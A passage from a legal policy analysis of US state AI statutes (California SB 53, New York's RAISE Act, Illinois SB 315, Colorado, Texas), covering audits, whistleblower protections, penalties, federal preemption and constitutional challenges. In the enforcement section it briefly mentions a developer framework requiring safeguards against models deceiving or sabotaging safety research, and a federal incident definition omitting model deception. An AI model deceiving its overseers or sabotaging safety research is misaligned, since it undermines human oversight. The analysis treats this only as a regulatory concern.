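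Illinois could also repeat the enforcement problem that the Comptroller found. The city's staff and the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and reached very different results, so having the information was not enough. The Illinois act requires officials to review developers' incident reports but does not require them to review audit reports. An official who read an audit report would need enough technical knowledge to notice, for example, that the auditor had accepted the developer's description of a test without examining the results.

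California has since required audits in a law on how AI is used. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the auditors check compliance with the law's own requirements, which include age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. This avoids another weakness of Illinois's law, under which a developer can make its audit easier by changing its own framework.

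### Employees who report dangers

An auditor comes once a year and depends on the developer for access, while an employee may see a problem the day it happens. California and Illinois both rely on employees as a second check.

Both states give special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report a violation of the frontier statute, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe the report, but it does not have to be correct.

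Suppose a member of a developer's biological risk team thinks a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. The company's framework allows the release, so nobody has broken the law. In California, the team member can warn the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. California's list omits Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, while Illinois includes its emergency management agency. Neither state's frontier statute protects an employee who tells a journalist.

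It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. The employer must also be a frontier developer, which outsiders may be unable to confirm. In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

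Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of law, now including violations of SB 53, to a government agency. A product engineer would be protected for reporting that the company skipped a test its framework required, but would not have the same protection for reporting that a model was dangerous if the company had followed every rule.

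Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

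### If the company retaliates

A covered employee in California can sue and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Lawyers disagree about damages. The institute expects a successful employee to receive them, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what a court can award.

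Illinois prohibits retaliation in similar words, but its frontier act doesn't give employees the right to sue or include retaliation among the violations that carry its main civil penalty. An employee would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new act leaves intact. Since 2025, the older act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee doesn't need to hold a particular kind of job, and the danger doesn't need to be catastrophic, so in some cases the older act offers stronger protection.

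New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. According to the institute, that law covers contractors as well as employees, and significant harm to even one person is enough. A contractor who tests models for a New York developer may therefore have better protection than one doing the same work in California, even though California's legislature wrote a whistleblower chapter specifically for AI.

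### The dispute over California's definition

California's bill originally protected contractors, board members and all employees. Legislators narrowed the protections to covered employees in early September 2025, shortly before the final vote, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well. Excluding contractors matters because developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, where people discover dangerous capabilities.

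The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect more workers and cover reports of a wider range of hazards. It also concluded that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, with an exception for predicted catastrophes. That conclusion is too harsh, because the exception is a large part of what the chapter covers and any employee can report a violation before anyone is hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof. However, SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a danger they expect to cause 30 deaths unless it also involves a violation, and few people can estimate such a number before risking their job.

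Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, defended the narrower version. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. Senator Wiener emphasized that the bill, unlike California's general whistleblower law, protects reports of unsafe practices that may be legal.

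Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict who may receive a report than who may make one. The California Legislature's *SB 53* already restricts the recipients to officials and people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Covering contractors too would not have let anyone publish a company's code. It could have led to more mistaken reports, which take time to investigate, but the requirement of reasonable cause would have limited them.

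A wider definition would not have ensured that anyone could act on a report. The institute notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The member of the biological risk team could make a well-founded, fully protected report, and the company could still lawfully release the model the next day. AB 1, if the legislature passes it, would allow Cal OES to respond with an emergency order.

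## Penalties and enforcement

A state can fine an AI developer for violating its own published framework, but ignoring a well-founded warning from its staff may not be illegal. In California, the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation, however much the company earns. Colorado's maximum fine for a missing notice about hiring software is $20,000 per violation. Because the state can count a separate violation for each applicant, a mid-sized employer could face a larger fine than the richest AI developer.

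| | Who enforces it | What the state must prove | Maximum penalty | Cure period | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A large developer failed to publish, send or report something required, made a prohibited false statement, or broke its own framework | $1 million per violation | None | Only covered employees, over whistleblower rights |
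| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day without a disclosure statement | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements | Same as California, or that the developer had no audit | Same as New York | None | No |
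| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general | A developer or deployer broke a duty on documents, notices, explanations, corrections, reviews or records | $20,000 per violation, counted for each consumer or transaction; $50,000 if the victim is elderly | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; ends in 2030 | No |
| Texas TRAIGA | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | For private companies, mainly a prohibited intention | $12,000 if curable, $200,000 if not; $40,000 a day if the violation continues | 60 days | No |

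The frontier statutes do not require proof that anybody was hurt or that the developer meant to break the law. They exempt reasonable statements made in good faith but not other violations, so a state can fine a company that violates its own framework because it honestly misread it. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and would presumably be lower for an honest mistake.

Legislators cut the maximum penalty in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York's amendments made the same tenfold cut.

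Texas requires the most proof and gives defendants the most ways to avoid a penalty. If a chatbot encourages users to hurt themselves, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires the attorney general to show that the company intended this. The attorney general can demand information about the system's purpose, data and safeguards after a consumer complains through the office's website. If the attorney general then finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it, document the fix and change its policies. A company that does all this pays no penalty. One that breaks its written assurance that the violation is fixed faces a fine of only $10,000 to $12,000 for that breach, although a continuing violation can lead to larger fines.

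The Texas act also excuses a company that discovers its own violation through red-teaming or feedback from others. Read literally, the act does not require the company to fix the violation. This protection goes too far, but it gives companies a reason to test. The frontier statutes have no similar protection.

### Counting violations

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger developer.

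Colorado's much smaller figure grows with the number of people affected. The state's consumer protection law, which FindLaw reproduces, treats a violation as separate "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved." If an employer uses a covered program on 1,000 applicants without notifying them, its maximum exposure is:

1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million

The employer's maximum penalty of $20 million is 20 times California's $1 million cap for one violation. If the employer also fails to explain its decision to the 900 applicants it rejects, the state could seek up to $18 million more. A landlord who screens 50 tenants without notifying them could face penalties of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for a frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report for a new model.

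Colorado's maximum penalties used to be much lower. LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018) gives the older text, which allowed $2,000 per violation and no more than $500,000 for a related series of violations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* later raised the penalty to $20,000 per violation, and the current general penalty has no cap for a series. The employer with 1,000 applicants now faces a maximum 40 times as high as before.

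A court is very unlikely to fine a small landlord $1 million for forgetting a notice. The attorney general must also offer a chance to cure the violation if a cure seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An employer can easily send a late explanation, but curing a missing notice after filling the job seems harder and might require writing to every applicant and reconsidering the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the right to cure ends on 1 January 2030, after which the attorney general can sue immediately.

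The frontier statutes do not specify how to count violations. Suppose a large developer releases a model in January and publishes the transparency report 200 days late. California's maximum penalty would be $1 million if this is one violation and $200 million if each day is a separate violation. The single-violation reading is probably right, at least in New York and Illinois, because legislators there wrote a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but left it out of the main penalty. California's act has no daily penalty.

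False statements are sometimes easier to count. An executive who repeats a false safety claim in 30 interviews has probably made 30 prohibited statements, with a combined maximum fine of $30 million. But it is less clear whether a false sentence on a website counts once, once for each day it stays up, or once for each reader.

A single decision can also violate several duties. If a developer skips a test its framework requires and then reports that the test took place, it has violated the framework and made a false statement. Its transparency report may also fail to comply, which would make three violations and a maximum of $3 million in California. In New York and Illinois, the total depends on the meaning of a "subsequent" violation. The maximum in each state is $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million) if the second and third violations in the same case count as subsequent, and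 $3 million if only a violation after an earlier judgment counts. On the higher reading, the three states together could seek $17 million over one release, which is only 0.034% of revenue for the company with $50 billion.

How violations are counted could matter even more in Texas, which sets minimum fines. Its ban on intentional discrimination concerns developing or deploying a system, so one biased hiring program is arguably one violation, which carries a fine of $80,000 to $200,000 if it cannot be cured. If each of 1,000 applicants counted as a separate violation, the minimum fine would be $80 million, and the court could not go below it.

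### The record so far

Of the five acts in the table, only those of California and Texas are in force so far.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The model had reached the high-risk level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

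OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model, writing that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

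The law does not clearly resolve this dispute. OpenAI did not have to revise its framework if the safety report only explained what the framework already meant. But if the report narrowed the promise, that looks like a material modification, which SB 53 requires a developer to publish in the framework with a justification. California's instruction to interpret the act liberally favours the stricter reading, though a court may hesitate to fine a company over an ambiguous sentence. The Midas Project cannot take the question to court because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. It is unclear whether Attorney General Rob Bonta took up the allegation.

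The break-in at Hugging Face produced a much broader response, mostly from states without a frontier statute. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office wrote to OpenAI that the company had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was actually isolated. Iowa led a coalition of 15 states that demanded more information and said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Pennsylvania joined the coalition on the same legal basis (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

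Later that month, Alabama opened its own investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the issue as whether the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" violated consumer protection law. In California, failing to report the break-in would be a weak ground for a case under SB 53, since Cal OES had said the act did not require a report.

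The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on 1 June, before the break-in, names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The main penalties in the frontier statutes apply only to the company, so this is another case of a state without such a statute seeking to reach further than those statutes do.

States have also used older laws to act against harmful uses of AI. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarizing patient records, over its claims about the tool's accuracy. The company paid no penalty. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included unfair automated lending decisions. New York City, by contrast, has a law specifically on hiring software but has enforced it weakly.

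The number of lawsuits will understate the effect of some of the new laws. If a Texas company fixes a violation within 60 days of a private notice, no lawsuit follows. Colorado's attorney general must report how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies missed them, starting in January 2028. That duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure, which expires on 1 January 2030, so the law requires only two reports. From 2027, California's attorney general must report anonymized information about whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, which may show whether employees are bringing the office possible cases.

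### Negligence and consumer protection

The frontier statutes add to a developer's other legal duties. People injured by someone using a model can still sue its developer, even if the developer fully followed its framework. In an ordinary negligence case, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injuries. New York's act expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else, such as the attacker, was responsible.

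A violation of a frontier statute could help an injured plaintiff prove negligence, even though the statutes create no right to sue over violations. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Illinois courts treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

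A developer would reply that SB 53 is a law about publishing documents, and the California Legislature did write that it intended "to create more transparency". But in the same sentence the Legislature added that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and the act requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. The plaintiff probably has the better argument if the developer broke a specific safety promise, but a much weaker one if it only published a report late.

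Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose the developer that promised to block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon released a model that blocked only 95%, and an attacker tried once and got through. The weaker filter lets through 5 attempts in 100. If the promised filter would have stopped 4 of those 5, there is an 80% chance that it would have stopped this one, which is enough in a civil case because the standard is generally a probability above 50%. But if the attacker could make 100 independent attempts, even the 99% filter would have failed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The developer could then argue that keeping its promise would probably have made no difference.

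Texas more firmly restricts private suits that rely on a breach of its act. The act "does not provide a basis for" a private suit over a violation of the act "or any other law". A plaintiff can still use the underlying facts, but probably cannot use the breach itself to establish a claim.

California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute, offers another route. It allows people who lost money through an unlawful business practice to seek repayment or a court order, often even when the law the business broke gives them no right to sue. A customer who bought access to a model because of a false safety statement might use it. A bystander injured in an attack, who paid the developer nothing, would have a harder case and would have to rely on negligence.

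The same law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total again depends on how violations are counted. If a false statement about safety misled 400 paying customers and a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum would match SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A frontier developer with millions of customers could face larger penalties under this older law than under SB 53.

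For use-based laws, the closest equivalent is a discrimination suit. The Colorado General Assembly left such suits in place and set rules for dividing fault. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 from a supermarket chain and the firm that made its hiring software, and the court finds the chain 70% at fault, the chain owes $70,000 and the software firm owes $30,000. The software firm is liable only if the chain used the program as the firm intended. Neither company can use their contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, so a software firm may still have to pay even if its standard terms disclaim all responsibility.

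### Whether small fines are enough

The argument for modest fines is that a violation also has other consequences for the developer. A lawsuit by the attorney general would produce bad publicity and could make public internal documents that injured people could use in their own lawsuits. If 60 people died and their families won an average of $5 million each, the developer would owe $300 million, or 300 times California's cap. Shareholders might also sue a publicly traded developer that had misled them about its safety practices.

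The Midas dispute somewhat supports this argument. OpenAI set out its reading of the framework in the safety report at release, before anyone had publicly accused it of a violation, which suggests it expected outsiders to hold it to the framework's wording. But the explanation took little effort, and OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards.

Delaying a release for testing costs a company much more than the fine it would expect for skipping the tests. If a new model will earn $500 million a year, another month of testing costs about $42 million in revenue. If the company sees a 10% chance that the state will prove the violation and fine it $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. Publicity and lawsuits would have to provide almost all the deterrence, and they work badly for violations that stay inside the company, because customers never hear about the skipped tests and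 nobody has an injury to sue over.

The fines are therefore probably large enough to get a company to publish a transparency report, which is cheap to write, but too small to make it hold back a valuable model. Fines based on revenue, or on training costs as in SB 1047, would deter such a release more reliably than a higher fixed cap.

Even when the law sets no cap on liability, a company cannot pay more than it is worth. The owners of a company worth $100 billion therefore lose no more from a disaster that causes $1 trillion in damage than from one that causes $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check the company's precautions beforehand, but none of the three frontier statutes requires it.

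## Federal preemption and constitutional limits

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. The main House proposals of 2026 would stop states from regulating at least some aspects of how companies develop AI models, but would mostly let them regulate how people use AI. Most duties in the frontier statutes concern development, so federal preemption threatens them much more than it threatens use-based laws.

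### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption covered both frontier model laws and laws on how AI is used. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It would have blocked Colorado's hiring rules as well as any frontier statute. More than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Negotiators cut the ten years to five, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

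President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. A draft of the order had named both SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, but the signed version singled out only Colorado's.

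An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot override a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute, or a rule that an agency makes under a statute can do that. The president also cannot attach conditions to federal money beyond those Congress has allowed. The privacy group EPIC takes the same view, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An order can still have practical effects, since the Justice Department may win a lawsuit and a poor state may drop a bill rather than risk losing a grant.

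### What section 121 would bar

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft released in June 2026, is much narrower than the moratorium. For three years, no state or city could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft's definition of development, quoted in Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, evaluating the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for deployment. Section 121 would probably bar a state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, because the developer's decision to release counts as development, even though the ban might look like a rule about deployment.

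States could still regulate how companies offer, distribute and use AI after deployment. They could also enforce generally applicable laws, such as civil rights and consumer privacy laws, and injured people could sue for negligence or over a defective product. The attorneys general who investigated OpenAI under consumer protection law could therefore have continued their investigations.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as "federalizing" the three frontier statutes. It separately lists laws the draft would preempt, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Whether "federalized" or preempted, the state laws would stop operating, but Congress would replace the frontier statutes, and not AB 2013, with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could help enforce.

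### Applying the wording to state laws

SB 53's safety framework is the clearest case, because it consists largely of rules for testing a model and deciding whether to release it. The duty to report incidents is a less clear case. If thieves steal a model's weights a year after its release and someone is hurt, California could argue that its reporting rule concerns events after deployment. A court would have to decide whether to judge the act as a whole or section by section.

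The whistleblower chapter regulates how employers treat staff, so it has a better chance of surviving. Its loss would matter because, as Bullock points out, the federal draft protects only people who report a violation of federal law. The draft would not protect the biological risk specialist from the earlier example, who reports a dangerous but lawful release.

SB 315's yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties, so the draft would probably preempt the audit along with those requirements. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, Illinois would have to delay its first required audit from 1 January 2028 to March 2030. Licensed federal auditors would audit developers instead.

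Bullock's view that section 121 would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 26-189 seems too strong for most of the act. The act requires the employer or bank that uses the software to provide notices, explanations and human reviews, and the draft expressly exempts laws on use. The requirement that a tool's developer describe the categories of its training data is more vulnerable to preemption. If AB 2013 regulates development by requiring such descriptions, Colorado's act arguably does too. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the rest. The supermarket would then still owe a rejected applicant an explanation but would get less help from the software firm in writing it.

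Texas's TRAIGA could be split in a similar way, because it prohibits both developing and deploying AI with certain intentions.

**A chatbot law.** Suppose a state wants to stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. It could write the law in any of these ways:

- The operator must run a separate filter that ends dangerous conversations and shows a helpline number.
- The developer must train the model on examples approved by psychologists and test it before release.
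- The operator must keep harmful replies below 1 in 10,000 conversations, by whatever method it likes.

The filter rule should survive preemption because it regulates use, but the training rule should not, because it regulates development. The target mentions neither use nor development, so whether it survives depends on how a court reads "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains.

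Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses displaced California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court reasoned that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. On the same reasoning, section 121 would displace a chatbot law that companies could realistically meet only by changing how they train a model.

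If the best filter reduces harmful replies to 1 in 2,000 conversations and only retraining gets them below 1 in 10,000, a court would probably strike down the state's target. The same target might be lawful two years later if filters improved enough. It is odd for a statute's validity to depend on how well filters work, and companies and regulators would spend a lot of money arguing about it.

Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If it does, the sponsors could have made this clear by adding an exemption for child safety laws.

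### The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause

The FRONTIER Act, which turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill in July, did add a preemption clause. Section 9 defines the laws it displaces by subject. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to reach existing duties as well as "new" ones. It expressly spares laws protecting minors and laws on how deployers and users use AI.

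The two clauses would probably have these effects:

| State law or proposal | Section 121 of the June draft | Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports | Fall | Fall |
| SB 315's audit | Falls | Falls |
| California's whistleblower chapter | Unclear | Survives |
| SB 27's proposed cap on research computing | Falls | Survives |
| Colorado's notices, explanations and reviews | Survive | Survive |
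| Colorado's duty to describe training data | At risk | Survives |
| A chatbot law that requires changes to training | Falls | Survives if it protects minors |

Surprisingly, Congress would displace California's mild disclosure law but leave room for SB 27's strict limit on AI research, because a cap on computing is neither a transparency rule nor an audit. A developer could still argue that the cap interferes with the federal scheme. Courts sometimes find that a federal statute displaces a state law it does not mention if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The same argument would arise over AB 1's emergency orders, since the FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary a similar power.

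The federal duties would not exactly match the state ones. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act, which requires at least $1 billion in such spending. No government would then require it to have a safety framework. But the federal penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day. A transparency report published 200 days late could cost a developer $200 million, compared with a probable maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

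Preemption could also leave a gap if it took effect before federal rules did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned against displacing state AI laws before federal evaluation methods and certified assessors exist. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and preemption began that day, those requirements might not exist until 28 August. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force.

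### The accord and the new Congress

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Nobody formally introduced the Great American AI Act as a whole. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill lapses if it has not passed when Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord does not displace any state law, so a developer that hires an auditor under it will still have to meet Illinois's requirements in 2028.

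Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Trahan, a Democrat, does not oppose preemption, but the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some Republicans also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

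In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. The most likely bargain is probably one in which stricter federal rules for frontier developers preempt state laws on frontier models but leave state laws on AI use mostly alone.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Courts can also block state laws without any new federal statute. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act before it took effect. The company argued that the act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violated the First Amendment because it would force xAI to change its model's answers to suit the state's views. It also argued that the act was too vague and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. It argued that the act denied people equal protection of the law because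 it restricted discrimination in general but exempted AI used to increase diversity.

xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked for the order that halted enforcement at the end of April, so the judge did not have to decide whether the act was constitutional. In May the legislature replaced the act and dropped the duty of care, the main target of xAI's suit. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law that no longer exists, but xAI could try to redirect its suit at the new act. Its case would be weaker, because the new act's duty to explain a decision does not require a model to give different answers.

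### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for requirements to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own services. These requirements must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.

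Colorado's notice that software will influence a hiring decision fits the easier test well, as does a statement that an applicant ranked low because the program recorded seven months of experience. The release date and supported languages in a frontier developer's transparency report are just as factual. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because experts disagree about how large that risk is and the developer has to give its own judgement.

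In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment by making companies take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against having to publish its view of catastrophic risk from AI.

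California would have good answers. A safety framework describes how a company tests and protects its own product, not what it thinks of its users' opinions, and the company chooses its own thresholds. Few state interests are also more compelling than preventing mass deaths. These answers are strongest for confidential reports to officials. A developer could argue against a publication requirement on the grounds that the state would learn just as much from a private report.

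SB 53's ban on misleading statements may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it covers interviews. The government can punish fraud, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects some false statements. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated is taking part in a political debate. A court might uphold the ban only for specific claims about the company's own models and safeguards, such as a false report of a test result.

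Among use-based laws, those on chatbots are the most exposed to free-speech challenges because they regulate conversation. Courts have long allowed states to keep sexual material from children, but a rule against simulating emotional dependence reaches much more ordinary conversation, and a company could challenge it as a restriction on content. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

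### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. A state law that favours local companies over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid, but none of the state AI laws openly does this. When a law treats local and out-of-state companies alike, courts apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and consider whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

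Use-based laws are fairly safe under this test because an employer with offices in 20 states can send the explanations Colorado requires only to applicants in Colorado. A frontier statute, in practice, affects how a developer treats its model everywhere, since the developer cannot sensibly train a separate one for California. SB 53 would probably still pass, because publishing a framework is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue and the possible benefit is large.

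The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork its residents eat comes from other states. The Court held that changing how farmers elsewhere raised pigs was not by itself enough reason to strike down the law. California had lost *Harris* eleven years earlier because of a federal statute on slaughterhouses, but the pork producers in *Ross* relied on the Commerce Clause alone. An express federal clause like section 121 is likewise a much greater threat to frontier statutes than a general complaint about interstate commerce.

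SB 27 would be harder to defend in court than SB 53 because a cap on research computing could slow experiments at a Texas data centre before they had produced anything for sale in California. *Ross* left some room to challenge laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. California would reply that a company has a connection if it is based in California or sells its models there, but this argument is weaker for the experiments themselves.

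### How states make room for federal and local law

The frontier statutes have their own ways to avoid duplicate incident reports. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal rule instead. Breaking that rule also violates SB 53, so the state can still seek a penalty. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying.

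New York and Illinois have similar clauses, but one federal rule might not satisfy all three states. The June draft's 15-day deadline matches California's but is much longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The draft's definition of an incident does not require actual harm but omits deception by a model, so even California could find it hard to judge whether the rule was equivalent.

These clauses cover only incident reports. A developer cannot use them to replace its state safety framework with a federal one, and they have effect only if Congress does not preempt the state statutes.

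States have also limited what their own cities can do, using much the same distinction that Congress is considering between regulating frontier developers and regulating how AI is used. The local-preemption clauses in SB 53 and the Illinois act prevent San Francisco from requiring its own safety framework from a frontier developer and Chicago from creating its own audit. But SB 53 does not stop San Francisco from regulating how the city's landlords use software to choose tenants.

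California's legislators thus accepted the argument for uniform rules when it limited their cities, while many of them opposed it when it would have limited the states. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because SB 53 replaced any local rules with its own duties, whereas the federal moratorium proposed in 2025 would have replaced state laws with almost nothing.

### One national rule or several state ones

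Supporters of preemption mainly object to having fifty different state laws. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent national standards support innovation better. There is also a democratic argument that people in the other 49 states use the same models as Californians but do not elect the legislators who write California's law.

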